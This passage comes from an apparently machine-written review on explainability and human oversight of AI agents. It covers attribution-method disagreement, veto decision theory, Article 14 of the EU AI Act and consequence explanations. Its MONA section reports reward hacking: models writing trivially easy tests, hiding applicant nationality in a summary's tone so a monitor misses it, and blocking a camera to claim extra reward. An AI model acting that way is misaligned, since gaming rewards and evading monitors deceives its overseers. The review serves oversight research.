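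In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) hid patches of satellite radar images from a network that finds floods. They varied the patches' size and shape and what replaced them, and some of the resulting attribution maps contradicted each other. Smooth water looks dark on radar, so a dark patch meant to remove information could itself look like a flood.

### How often methods disagree

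Krishna and colleagues were the first to measure this disagreement systematically. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the raw values could not be compared between methods.

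The measures in the study are based on these answers. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. For $k=1$, Shapley values and occlusion have a feature agreement of 0 in both cases above.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods:

- the gradient;
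- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input;
- the gradient multiplied by the input;
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance between them;
- KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP;
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input.

One test used a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, so one method tended to rank features high that the other ranked low. For a network that classified news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

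For images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. KernelSHAP and LIME, which scored whole segments of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the sample sizes until the scores settled, and for the defendants' data they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features. The pattern of disagreement also suggests that the methods measure different quantities. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but on the defendants' data these two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Multiplying by the input makes a large difference because a feature whose value is 0 then scores 0,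 however steeply the output depends on it.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. For about a third of the reasons they gave, participants cited the method's theory or publication date, and for another third they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. The second reason is worrying for oversight because an explanation chosen for matching the overseer's expectations is unlikely to correct them.

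The paper also reports that 86% of responses gave either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, those who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how accurately each explanation reflected the model.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a mathematical result from *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The result is instead about whether a person who sees only the scores can infer how the model behaves.

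Suppose someone uses the scores to judge whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output, perhaps choosing partly at random. Their *sensitivity* is the probability that they answer "raise" when that is correct, and their *specificity* is the probability that they don't answer "raise" when it is incorrect. Both are calculated for the least favourable model that fits the description. A person who ignores the scores and guesses has a specificity equal to one minus their sensitivity.

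The theorem makes assumptions about both the method and the models:

- The method is *complete* and *linear*, as Shapley values are: its scores add up to the difference from the baseline output, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in either way near the input and make up the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

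Under these assumptions, specificity is at most one minus sensitivity, so predictions based on the scores are not guaranteed to be better than random guessing. For example, someone who uses the scores to recognise 90% of the cases where the output would rise may also wrongly expect a rise in at least 90% of the cases where it would fall.

The one-feature models $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=3x-2x^2$ show why. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from its baseline of 0 to its current value of 1, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Suppose a person who sees a score of 1 is asked whether to raise or lower the feature to increase the output. If they answer "raise" with probability $p$, they are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$.

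Like SHAP, integrated gradients are complete and linear, so the theorem also covers them. The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes the two models with scores of 1 and −1. However, it can understate the effect of larger changes. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output $1-e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is uninformative about every real network or that two methods must give different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model on the inputs in question. At $x=1.1$, $f$ gives 1.1 and $g$ gives 0.88, so we can distinguish them without any attribution.

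### Equally good models with different top features

Another impossibility result does concern disagreement, though between models and not between methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that are correlated, so that some equally good models rely more on one and others rely more on another. It proves that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it follows what each model relies on.
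- It is stable, so it stays the same across equally good models.
- It is complete, which here means that it always places one of the two features above the other.

The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. A faithful ranking must put the features in opposite orders for two such models, while a stable ranking must put them in the same order. One way to avoid this conflict is to give up completeness and report a tie.

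*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction differ in their SHAP scores. The study trained four types of decision-tree model and a logistic regression (a linear model) on 24 datasets, then compared pairs of models on cases where all five made the same prediction. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and 8.0% had none of the top three in common. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.

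The study calls these pairs "prediction-equivalent", meaning only that they agreed on the cases compared, on average 68.3% of the test cases. Their scores also came from different algorithms, exact for the trees and sampling-based for the logistic regression, which may have added to the differences.

Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. In the main supporting experiment, two runs of the same tree method, XGBoost, with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. However, the two XGBoost runs may have produced the same model, because XGBoost does not sample data or features at random with its default settings.

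The results for neural networks are more relevant to learned policies. Pairs of neural networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.552, and 34.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5. Suppose developers retrain the warfarin agent and it recommends the same dose, but the SHAP plot changes. The new plot may correctly show that the agent now relies on different inputs, but it gives the pharmacist no reason to trust the dose more or less than before.

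### When methods agree

Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they are right. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermark.

The networks trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 in every test.

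All five attribution methods in the study still highlighted the watermark, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

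The bright patches may be accurate. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had one, so the watermark probably affected their outputs. But someone checking for a learned shortcut would see the same bright patch whether or not the network had learned one, and comparing several methods would make them more confident that it had.

Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different attribution methods give more similar explanations, and developers can adjust how much disagreement remains. If a developer has used it, two matching plots provide less independent confirmation because they match partly as a result of the training goal.

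### Saliency maps of Atari agents

These measurements all come from models that make single predictions, and there is little direct evidence about learned policies. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) made the most relevant comparison in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They knew of no earlier study that had computed how accurately different saliency methods reflect such agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods that alter the screen: occlusion, LIME, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, RISE (which combines the effects of many random masks) and SARFA (which looks for effects specific to the chosen action).

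The first test was a *parameter-randomisation check*, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the new saliency maps with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods for image classifiers, failed this check.

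Most of the methods passed the randomisation check on the Atari agents, but the blurring maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action. The formula for these maps adds up the changes in the scores of all actions. When the team counted only the chosen action, the maps became much more dependent on the learned parameters, whereas using black circles instead of blurring made almost no difference. A map that mixes in all the other actions is a poor guide for an overseer deciding about one. Passing the check rules out one serious fault but does not prove that a map is accurate.

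The second test starts with a completely altered screen and restores about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, beginning with those the map rates highest. If the map is accurate, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly, so the area under the curve should be large.

The result depends on which output the method measures. A deep Q-network's value for an action combines how good the situation is with the action's *advantage*, which is how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Suppose three actions have values of 50, 49 and 48, and hiding the game score lowers each by 20. Occlusion rates the game score as very important because the chosen action's value falls from 50 to 30, but SARFA gives it an importance of zero because the differences between the actions stay the same.

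Huber and colleagues measured both outputs, and they altered the screen in two ways, with black or with random pixels. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man, with a randomly generated map for comparison:

| Output | Altered pixels | Occlusion | Blurring | RISE | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Action value | Random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
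| Advantage | Black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage | Random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

SARFA did best on the advantage with black pixels and worst with random ones. When the team made SARFA alter the screen with noise, its result for random pixels rose to 1.12, but its results for black pixels fell to about the level of a random map. The test therefore partly measures whether a method alters the screen in the same way the test does. The results also varied greatly between states. Occlusion, for example, averaged 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2.

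None of the SARFA maps the team inspected highlighted the game score, but all the other methods regularly did. One would expect this if the score helps the network estimate how well the game is going but matters little for the next move. Both kinds of map could then be right, but an overseer would be wrong to treat the highlighted score as a reason for the move.

The benchmark covers four agents trained with one algorithm, and it leaves out gradient-based methods and others that use the network's internal structure. It also doesn't measure how often two maps would lead an overseer to different decisions.

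### Whether fixing the question is enough

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because every method depends on assumptions and different assumptions answer different questions. In their view, disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function (the rule that gives the payoff of a subset of features), a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a way of altering the input. They propose four steps:

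1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions, including whether they use marginal or conditional replacement, and their baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not explain the difference.

These four steps are good advice for an analyst and would clear up many of the disagreements above, but they are not quite sufficient. For $f_A$, occlusion and Shapley values use the same output, features and replacement values, and neither has any approximation error. An analyst following the steps would therefore report a substantive disagreement, even though the two methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey's longer reporting checklist already includes how a method combines subsets of features, and this would be easy to add to the four steps.

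An overseer who sees only one heatmap is in a weaker position than the analyst, because they can't see that another method disagrees. Suppose the heatmap shows Shapley values for the controller with $f_A$, and feature 3 is the brightest. The overseer may conclude that sensor 3 is the one to double-check before allowing the action, even though a fault in sensor 3 cannot change the decision and a fault in sensor 1 or 2 can.

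The designers could prevent this mistake by putting a question on the screen, such as "Would the controller still act if this reading were 0?" For $f_A$, the answer is no for readings 1 and 2 and yes for reading 3. For $f_B$, the answer is yes for all three, so the screen would also have to show that setting readings 1 and 2 to 0 together would stop the action. Running the controller on the altered readings answers these questions directly, and the designers can choose the questions before deployment, so the overseer doesn't have to study a method's assumptions for every action.

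Specifying the question that attribution methods should answer helps only if the overseer needs that answer. Even if every method correctly identified the low INR as the main reason for the proposed dose increase, the pharmacist would still have no forecast of whether the INR would overshoot.

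## What an overseer must know to veto an action

Blocking the large dose increase would avoid its risk, but the patient would stay on the old dose, and the INR would probably stay low for another week before the agent made a new proposal. The overseer is therefore choosing between letting the proposed action go ahead and replacing it with a *fallback*, such as keeping the current dose, after which the same policy continues from the resulting state.

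Let $U(x)$ be the expected value, by the overseer's standards, of everything that follows if $x$ happens now. Vetoing action $a$ in favour of fallback $b$ is correct when

$$U(b) > U(a)$$

This is close to comparing the action values $q^\pi(s,b)$ and $q^\pi(s,a)$, except that the overseer may care about harms that the reward leaves out and may also block some later actions. A veto can be correct in this sense even if the blocked dose would have been harmless, because the overseer can only go by what is likely.

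### The threshold for a veto

Suppose that letting an action proceed gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful, while a veto costs 1. If the probability of harm is $p$, proceeding is worth

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

and a veto is worth −1. The two are equal at $p = 0.1$, so the overseer should veto when the chance of harm exceeds 0.1. For a gain $G$, a loss $L$ and a veto cost $c$, the threshold is $(G+c)/(G+L)$.

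The veto threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss is 1,000, the overseer should veto at any risk above about 1.1%. If instead the fallback is dangerous, with a loss of 45, the threshold rises to 50%.

This calculation assumes that the agent won't propose the action again after a veto. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.2, so proceeding is worth −12 and a veto is worth −1. If the agent repeats its proposal next week and the overseer approves it, the veto has only postponed the risk, and the total is −13. Vetoing the proposal every week is better than proceeding only if the agent stops proposing it within 11 weeks. An overseer therefore needs to know what the policy will do after a veto as well as after the action.

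### What a warning is worth

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals are harmful. An overseer who knows only this should approve everything, for an average result of 4.5. A perfect warning would let the overseer block exactly the harmful proposals, raising the average to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45. An explanation that looks the same in harmful and harmless cases leaves the probability of harm at 5%, so the overseer should still approve everything, and the average stays at 4.5.

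Most warnings are somewhere in between. If the overseer vetoes a share $H$ of the harmful proposals and a share $F$ of the harmless ones, the average result is $4.5 + 4.95H - 10.45F$.

| Overseer's information | Harmful proposals vetoed | Harmless proposals vetoed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, approves everything | 0% | 0% | 4.50 |
| Perfect warning | 100% | 0% | 9.45 |
| Good warning | 90% | 10% | 7.91 |
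| Warning with many false alarms | 90% | 50% | 3.73 |
| Uninformative plot that sometimes looks alarming | 20% | 20% | 3.40 |

An uninformative explanation does no harm if the overseer ignores it, but it lowers the average payoff by 1.1 per proposal if it prompts random vetoes. An overseer who vetoes 90% of harmful actions but also half of the harmless ones does worse than one who approves everything.

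*Signal detection theory*, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two influences on these figures. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and *response bias* is how readily they raise the alarm. The theory's usual model assumes that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmful cases and another for harmless ones. Under this model, the overseer with many false alarms could do better by demanding stronger evidence before blocking an action, even with the same sensitivity. With the best threshold for these stakes, they would catch only 52% of the harmful actions and block 11% of the harmless ones, and the average result would rise from 3.73 to 5.93.

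Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI outputs. They give examples of how the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity and response bias. They also extend the theory to unfair outputs, and point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. When consequences are delayed, someone similarly has to choose how far ahead to look before calling an action harmful. In the invented dosing example, the large increase looked better until day 5 and worse from day 6.

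*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection. It names three conditions for success: the relevant information is available in time, the overseer notices it, and they interpret it correctly. Delay mainly undermines the first condition. A clearer display or better training can't help the pharmacist notice an overshoot that has not yet produced any sign.

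Delay also makes it harder for the overseer to learn from experience. Gaube and colleagues recommend feedback on past outcomes, but in slow processes the overseer may make dozens more decisions before getting any. The overseer never gets feedback on a vetoed action, such as a blocked dose, because nobody finds out what it would have done.

### Why behaviour scores do not settle a veto

The case against using behaviour attribution to decide on a veto has three premises:

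1. Whether a veto is correct depends on how the environment responds to the action and to the fallback, on how much the possible results matter, and on what the policy and the overseer do later.
2. A behaviour score depends on the policy, the current state, the reference distribution and the method's formula.
3. Everything in the second premise can stay the same while the consequences change enough to make a veto correct in one case and wrong in another.

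Therefore, no rule for turning behaviour scores into vetoes is correct in every case. The first premise comes from the definition of a veto, and the second from the formulas for the scores. The example of plants A and B proves the third, because opening the valve had identical scores in both but spoiled the batch only in B.

Behaviour scores are not enough on their own, but they can be evidence. Suppose most harmful proposals at one hospital come with an unusually high score for body weight. A high score would then indicate a higher probability of harm, as any correlated symptom would. But someone would have to establish this link from the results of past cases, and it might not hold for a new group of patients or a retrained policy.

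The outcome also depends on the policy's later actions, including how the agent would respond to a high INR on day 4. Running the policy with a high INR would show that response directly, while behaviour scores might only help the pharmacist guess it.

### A sensor that the overseer knows is broken

A broken sensor is a more serious challenge to the argument. Suppose the overseer knows that the valve's pressure sensor is stuck on "high", and a plot shows that the controller is about to open the valve largely because of that sensor. This looks like a good reason for a veto, even though the plot contains no forecast.

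A controller's choice of an action is often a good reason to allow it. If a controller normally opens a valve only when the pressure is high, its choice to open the valve is some evidence that opening it is safe. But if the pressure sensor is stuck on a high reading, the controller would make the same choice at low pressure, so the choice is no longer evidence that the pressure is high. An attribution can reveal when a particular decision has this problem.

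The overseer still has to get the size of the risk from another source, because the plot doesn't show how often opening the valve at low pressure does harm. Suppose the pressure is actually low 30% of the time, and opening at high pressure does harm in 5% of cases. If opening at low pressure does harm in 50% of cases, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 18.5%, and the overseer should veto. If it does harm in only 10% of cases, the total is 6.5%, and the overseer should let the valve open and then get the sensor repaired.

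An overseer is therefore justified in vetoing an action that relies on a faulty input if the reading is probably wrong now, a correct reading might change the action, and going ahead is worse in expectation than the fallback. The overseer can check the second condition by running the controller with the other reading. This is safer than trusting an attribution score, since some attribution methods assign importance to inputs that the controller never reads.

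In other cases, the policy needs retraining but the action should go ahead. The warfarin agent might give weight to the clinic's name, for example, because one clinic in its training records had sicker patients. This will cause errors if the clinics' patients change, but today's dose may still be right. Blocking it wouldn't stop the agent from relying on the clinic's name, and could harm the patient.

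Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between *real-time oversight*, in which people halt or override single outputs, and *systemic oversight*, in which they use evidence from many cases to redesign or retrain a system. Attribution scores seem better suited to systemic oversight. The two kinds of oversight can also work together. For example, a pharmacist could approve the dose and tell the agent's developers that it gave weight to clinic names.

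### What an explanation can add for an ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a general way to measure whether an explanation helps with a decision. They consider a person who must choose an action $a$ without knowing the true situation $s$, such as whether a dose would be harmful. The result has a utility $u(a,s)$. Before choosing, the person receives a signal $V$, which may include the patient's data, the model's output and an explanation. The best average result that anyone could achieve with this signal is

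$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid V=v]\right]$$

Without any signal, the best average result is $R_\varnothing$, and the difference $R_V - R_\varnothing$ is the *value of information*. In the example with a 5% risk, a perfect warning is worth 9.45 − 4.5 = 4.95.

Their central result concerns an explanation $Z$ that someone computes from the features $X$ and the model's output $\hat Y$. For an ideal reasoner who already has both, the explanation adds nothing:

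$$R_{X \cup \hat Y \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat Y}$$

The ideal reasoner knows the probability of every combination of signals and situations. Since $X$ and $\hat Y$ determine $Z$, also seeing $Z$ can't change any of the reasoner's probabilities. If $X$ contains everything the model uses, the model's output is redundant too.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways in which people fall short of ideal reasoning. Some work from a blurred version of the data, and others have the right beliefs but do not always choose the best action. An explanation can help the first group if the truth is easier to infer from the explanation than from the raw data, and its value comes entirely from making up for the reader's limitations.

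The same result applies to forecasts of consequences. An ideal pharmacist could calculate the chance of an overshoot from the patient's data and the proposed dose, and would learn nothing from seeing that forecast on the screen. So the theorem alone is no reason to prefer a forecast to a SHAP plot.

It is better to compare explanations by what each conveys by itself, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure as $R_Z - R_\varnothing$. By this measure, even a rough forecast can beat a plot that looks the same in harmful and harmless cases. They estimated the measure for a biopsy decision, using a large set of chest X-rays. A similar past case conveyed more than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations conveyed much less than the full data.

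People may also fail to use the information they get, or improve for some other reason. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. LIME heatmaps over the words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words LIME chose.

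In one test of explanations for auditing a model, the top three internal features alone contained nearly all the useful information. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points when the auditor received them, but the auditor was a language model used in place of a person, so this is weak evidence about human overseers.

### The information a veto needs

An overseer with a perfectly reliable alarm could veto actions without an explanation. If there is no such alarm, the overseer has to compare $U(a)$ with $U(b)$, and this comparison determines what an explanation should contain.

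Most obviously, the overseer needs to know what the action is expected to lead to, how likely that outcome is, and when it would happen. "The INR may rise too far" is not enough, because in the running example the overseer should approve the action if the probability is 5% and block it if the probability is 20%. The timing matters because it determines whether another test or dose will come before the harm.

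The overseer needs the same forecast for the fallback. A 20% chance of harm from changing the dose is a good reason to keep the current dose if the current dose is safe, but not if keeping it gives the patient a 30% chance of an equally serious clot. As the repeated proposals showed, the forecast for the fallback must also include what the agent would do next.

The overseer must also know the last moment at which someone can undo the action or prevent its harm. Suppose a test on day 4 reveals every harmful case, and correcting the dose then limits the loss to 5. Approving the action is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, almost as much as with a perfect warning at the start, and the threshold for a veto rises from 10% to 73%. But if the last chance to correct the dose is on day 3, the test comes too late and the threshold returns to 10%.

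Finally, the overseer needs to know how reliable the forecast is, especially in cases like the current one. Suppose a forecast gives a 2% risk, but it fails 30% of the time in unfamiliar states, and the true risk is 40% when it fails. The overall risk in an unfamiliar state is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 13.4%, so the overseer should veto the action despite the low forecast.

For the warfarin patient, an explanation with all these parts could still be short. It might give a 20% chance that the large dose increase takes the INR above 4, most likely after day 7. For the current dose, it might give a 1% chance of that, but also show that the INR would probably stay below 2 all week. It might add that a test on day 4 would usually reveal the problem early enough to lower the dose, and that harm followed about one in five past forecasts of 20%.

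These invented figures illustrate the practical difference from an attribution plot. An overseer could see from them a third option, which is to approve the increase on condition that the patient is tested on day 4.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight will be a legal duty for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

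- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this;
- to decide not to use the output, or to override or reverse it;
- to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

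The last two points let the overseer veto an action. Requiring a safe state also addresses the fallback, although some systems may have no safe way to halt partway through a task. A dose is equally hard to reverse once the patient has swallowed it.

Article 14 is less specific about what the overseer must know. It doesn't mention forecasts of consequences, their timing or the point of no return, and a provider could offer a SHAP plot as one of the tools for interpretation. The text doesn't settle whether a SHAP plot alone would meet the general duty to make oversight effective.

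*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a legal assessment by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that makes a similar point. The Act specifies little about technical design, so the provider is mainly responsible for choosing suitable measures. The organisation that uses the system must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Another talk at the seminar proposed that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 goes into more detail about control than about which facts the overseer needs.

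These duties do not apply yet. The original law would have applied in full by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set later dates for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by the laws in Annex I. A warfarin dosing tool, as a medical device, would probably be in the second group. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

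### Blocking actions during training

Some researchers have tried to make explanations less necessary by bringing human judgement into training. In an early example, *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and block every action that would cause a catastrophe. A second model learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking.

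The method prevented every catastrophe without slowing the agent's learning when the catastrophes were simple to recognise. When they were more complex, it reduced their number but did not eliminate them, partly because the agent found situations in which the imitating model failed. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would need more human labour than is feasible in harder environments. For instance, if one action in 10,000 is catastrophic and the agent acts once a second, a person would have to watch for about 278 hours to see 100 examples.

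The person in this scheme must recognise a catastrophic action before it happens, but doesn't need an explanation of the agent's reasons. Recognising the action in time is realistic when the harm follows almost immediately. If the harm comes 20 steps later, the person will approve some harmful actions, and the model will learn to approve them too.

### Training an agent on one-step approval

A newer method removes an agent's incentive to pursue long plans that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, each of which may look harmless by itself. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

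$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards the agent expects to earn later. MONA leaves them out, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that under these conditions the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

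They compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but very easy to pass, followed by poor programs. MONA's programs scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The data rewarded the use of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision.
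- In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. With MONA, it pushed in a single box.

In the programming task, the first step earns the same reward for valid and correct tests whether they are easy or thorough. Easy tests have an advantage only in the second step, which MONA doesn't count when it trains the first.

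How the overseer forms the approval matters a great deal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model complete the decision and used the reward it obtained as the approval. The hidden hints came back because they helped the copy earn a higher reward.

A simulated outcome may be excellent evidence for deciding whether to veto a single action. But if developers also train the agent on simulated outcomes, or on vetoes based on them, the agent may learn actions that only look good in the simulation. It would be safer to keep at least some of the simulated outcomes used for oversight out of training.

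There is little evidence that a practical overseer could supply the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained classifier. The figures below for ordinary training and ideal approval come from the original team's released data, and the last row comes from Heath's best run.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
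| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is not very reassuring, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it is unclear what learned approval would produce with as many steps.

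MONA's design does not prevent single-step hacks, and it would probably also rule out brilliant moves that no overseer could have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, because they expected people to detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. Developers would need to reconsider that advice as agents become more capable.

For the pharmacist, MONA would move much of the difficult judgement to training. The approval $r^A$ requires the same forecast as a veto, but during training an overseer could spend weeks on it and consult other experts. The agent would then have less incentive to propose doses that make no sense to its overseers. It could still propose a harmful dose that they had wrongly approved in training, and a pharmacist who made the same forecasting mistake would approve it too.

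## Explanations that state expected consequences

A *consequence explanation* states what is likely to follow from an action, and when. The pharmacist needs one for the large dose increase and one for keeping the current dose. Because the value function combines all the consequences into a single number, many of the methods work by splitting that number into components.

### Splitting the return by kind of reward

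*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul et al., 2019) describes agents that keep a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, such as a penalty for crashing or for using fuel. Each estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected return from rewards of kind $c$ alone, and the estimates add up to the ordinary action value. Subtracting one action's estimates from another's, kind by kind, shows why the agent prefers one of the two actions.

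Suppose this comparison of the large dose increase with the current dose gives +7 for fewer clots, +3 for more days in range, −5 for minor bleeding and −1 for fatal bleeding. The total is +4, so the agent prefers the increase. A long list of reasons can overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together, and just enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in that set is needed. Here it would contain only the +7 for clots and the −5 for minor bleeding.

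The short version leaves out fatal bleeding, which scores only −1 because it is rare. That −1 could stand for a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. An overseer should have the full list because it at least includes fatal bleeding.

The estimates are only right if they all assume the same later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each one towards

$$r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

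where $a^+$ is the action the agent would take next, given all its rewards. An earlier algorithm, HRA, instead let each estimate assume whichever next action was best for its own kind of reward. In a small grid world, the HRA agent reached the square directly below a treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its estimate for gold assumed that it would go for some gold next, and its estimate for treasure assumed that it would go for the treasure. The agent did neither, so the forecast described a future that its own policy would never produce.

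Separate estimates also exposed faults that a single value would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, HRA predicted large positive returns from penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. Agents trained with the corrected method landed safely, but near the ground their choices depended mostly on *shaping rewards*, extra points that designers add for things like low speed to guide learning. The crash penalty hardly affected the comparison between actions. An overseer would want to know this, although the scores still don't show when anything will happen.

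### Simulating the likeliest future

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had already proposed running the policy forward in a model of the environment. Their method picks the most probable next state at each step and uses classifiers to translate the resulting states and actions into outcomes that a person has named in advance, such as "in a trap" or "at the goal". A text template turns these into sentences.

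The user can also ask why the agent didn't do something else. The method then builds a second policy by adding a bonus to the value of the actions in the user's question. The bonus is proportional to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state. It is nearly zero at $d = 3\sigma$, so the second policy gradually returns to the agent's own. The explanation lists the outcomes that occur under only one of the two policies.

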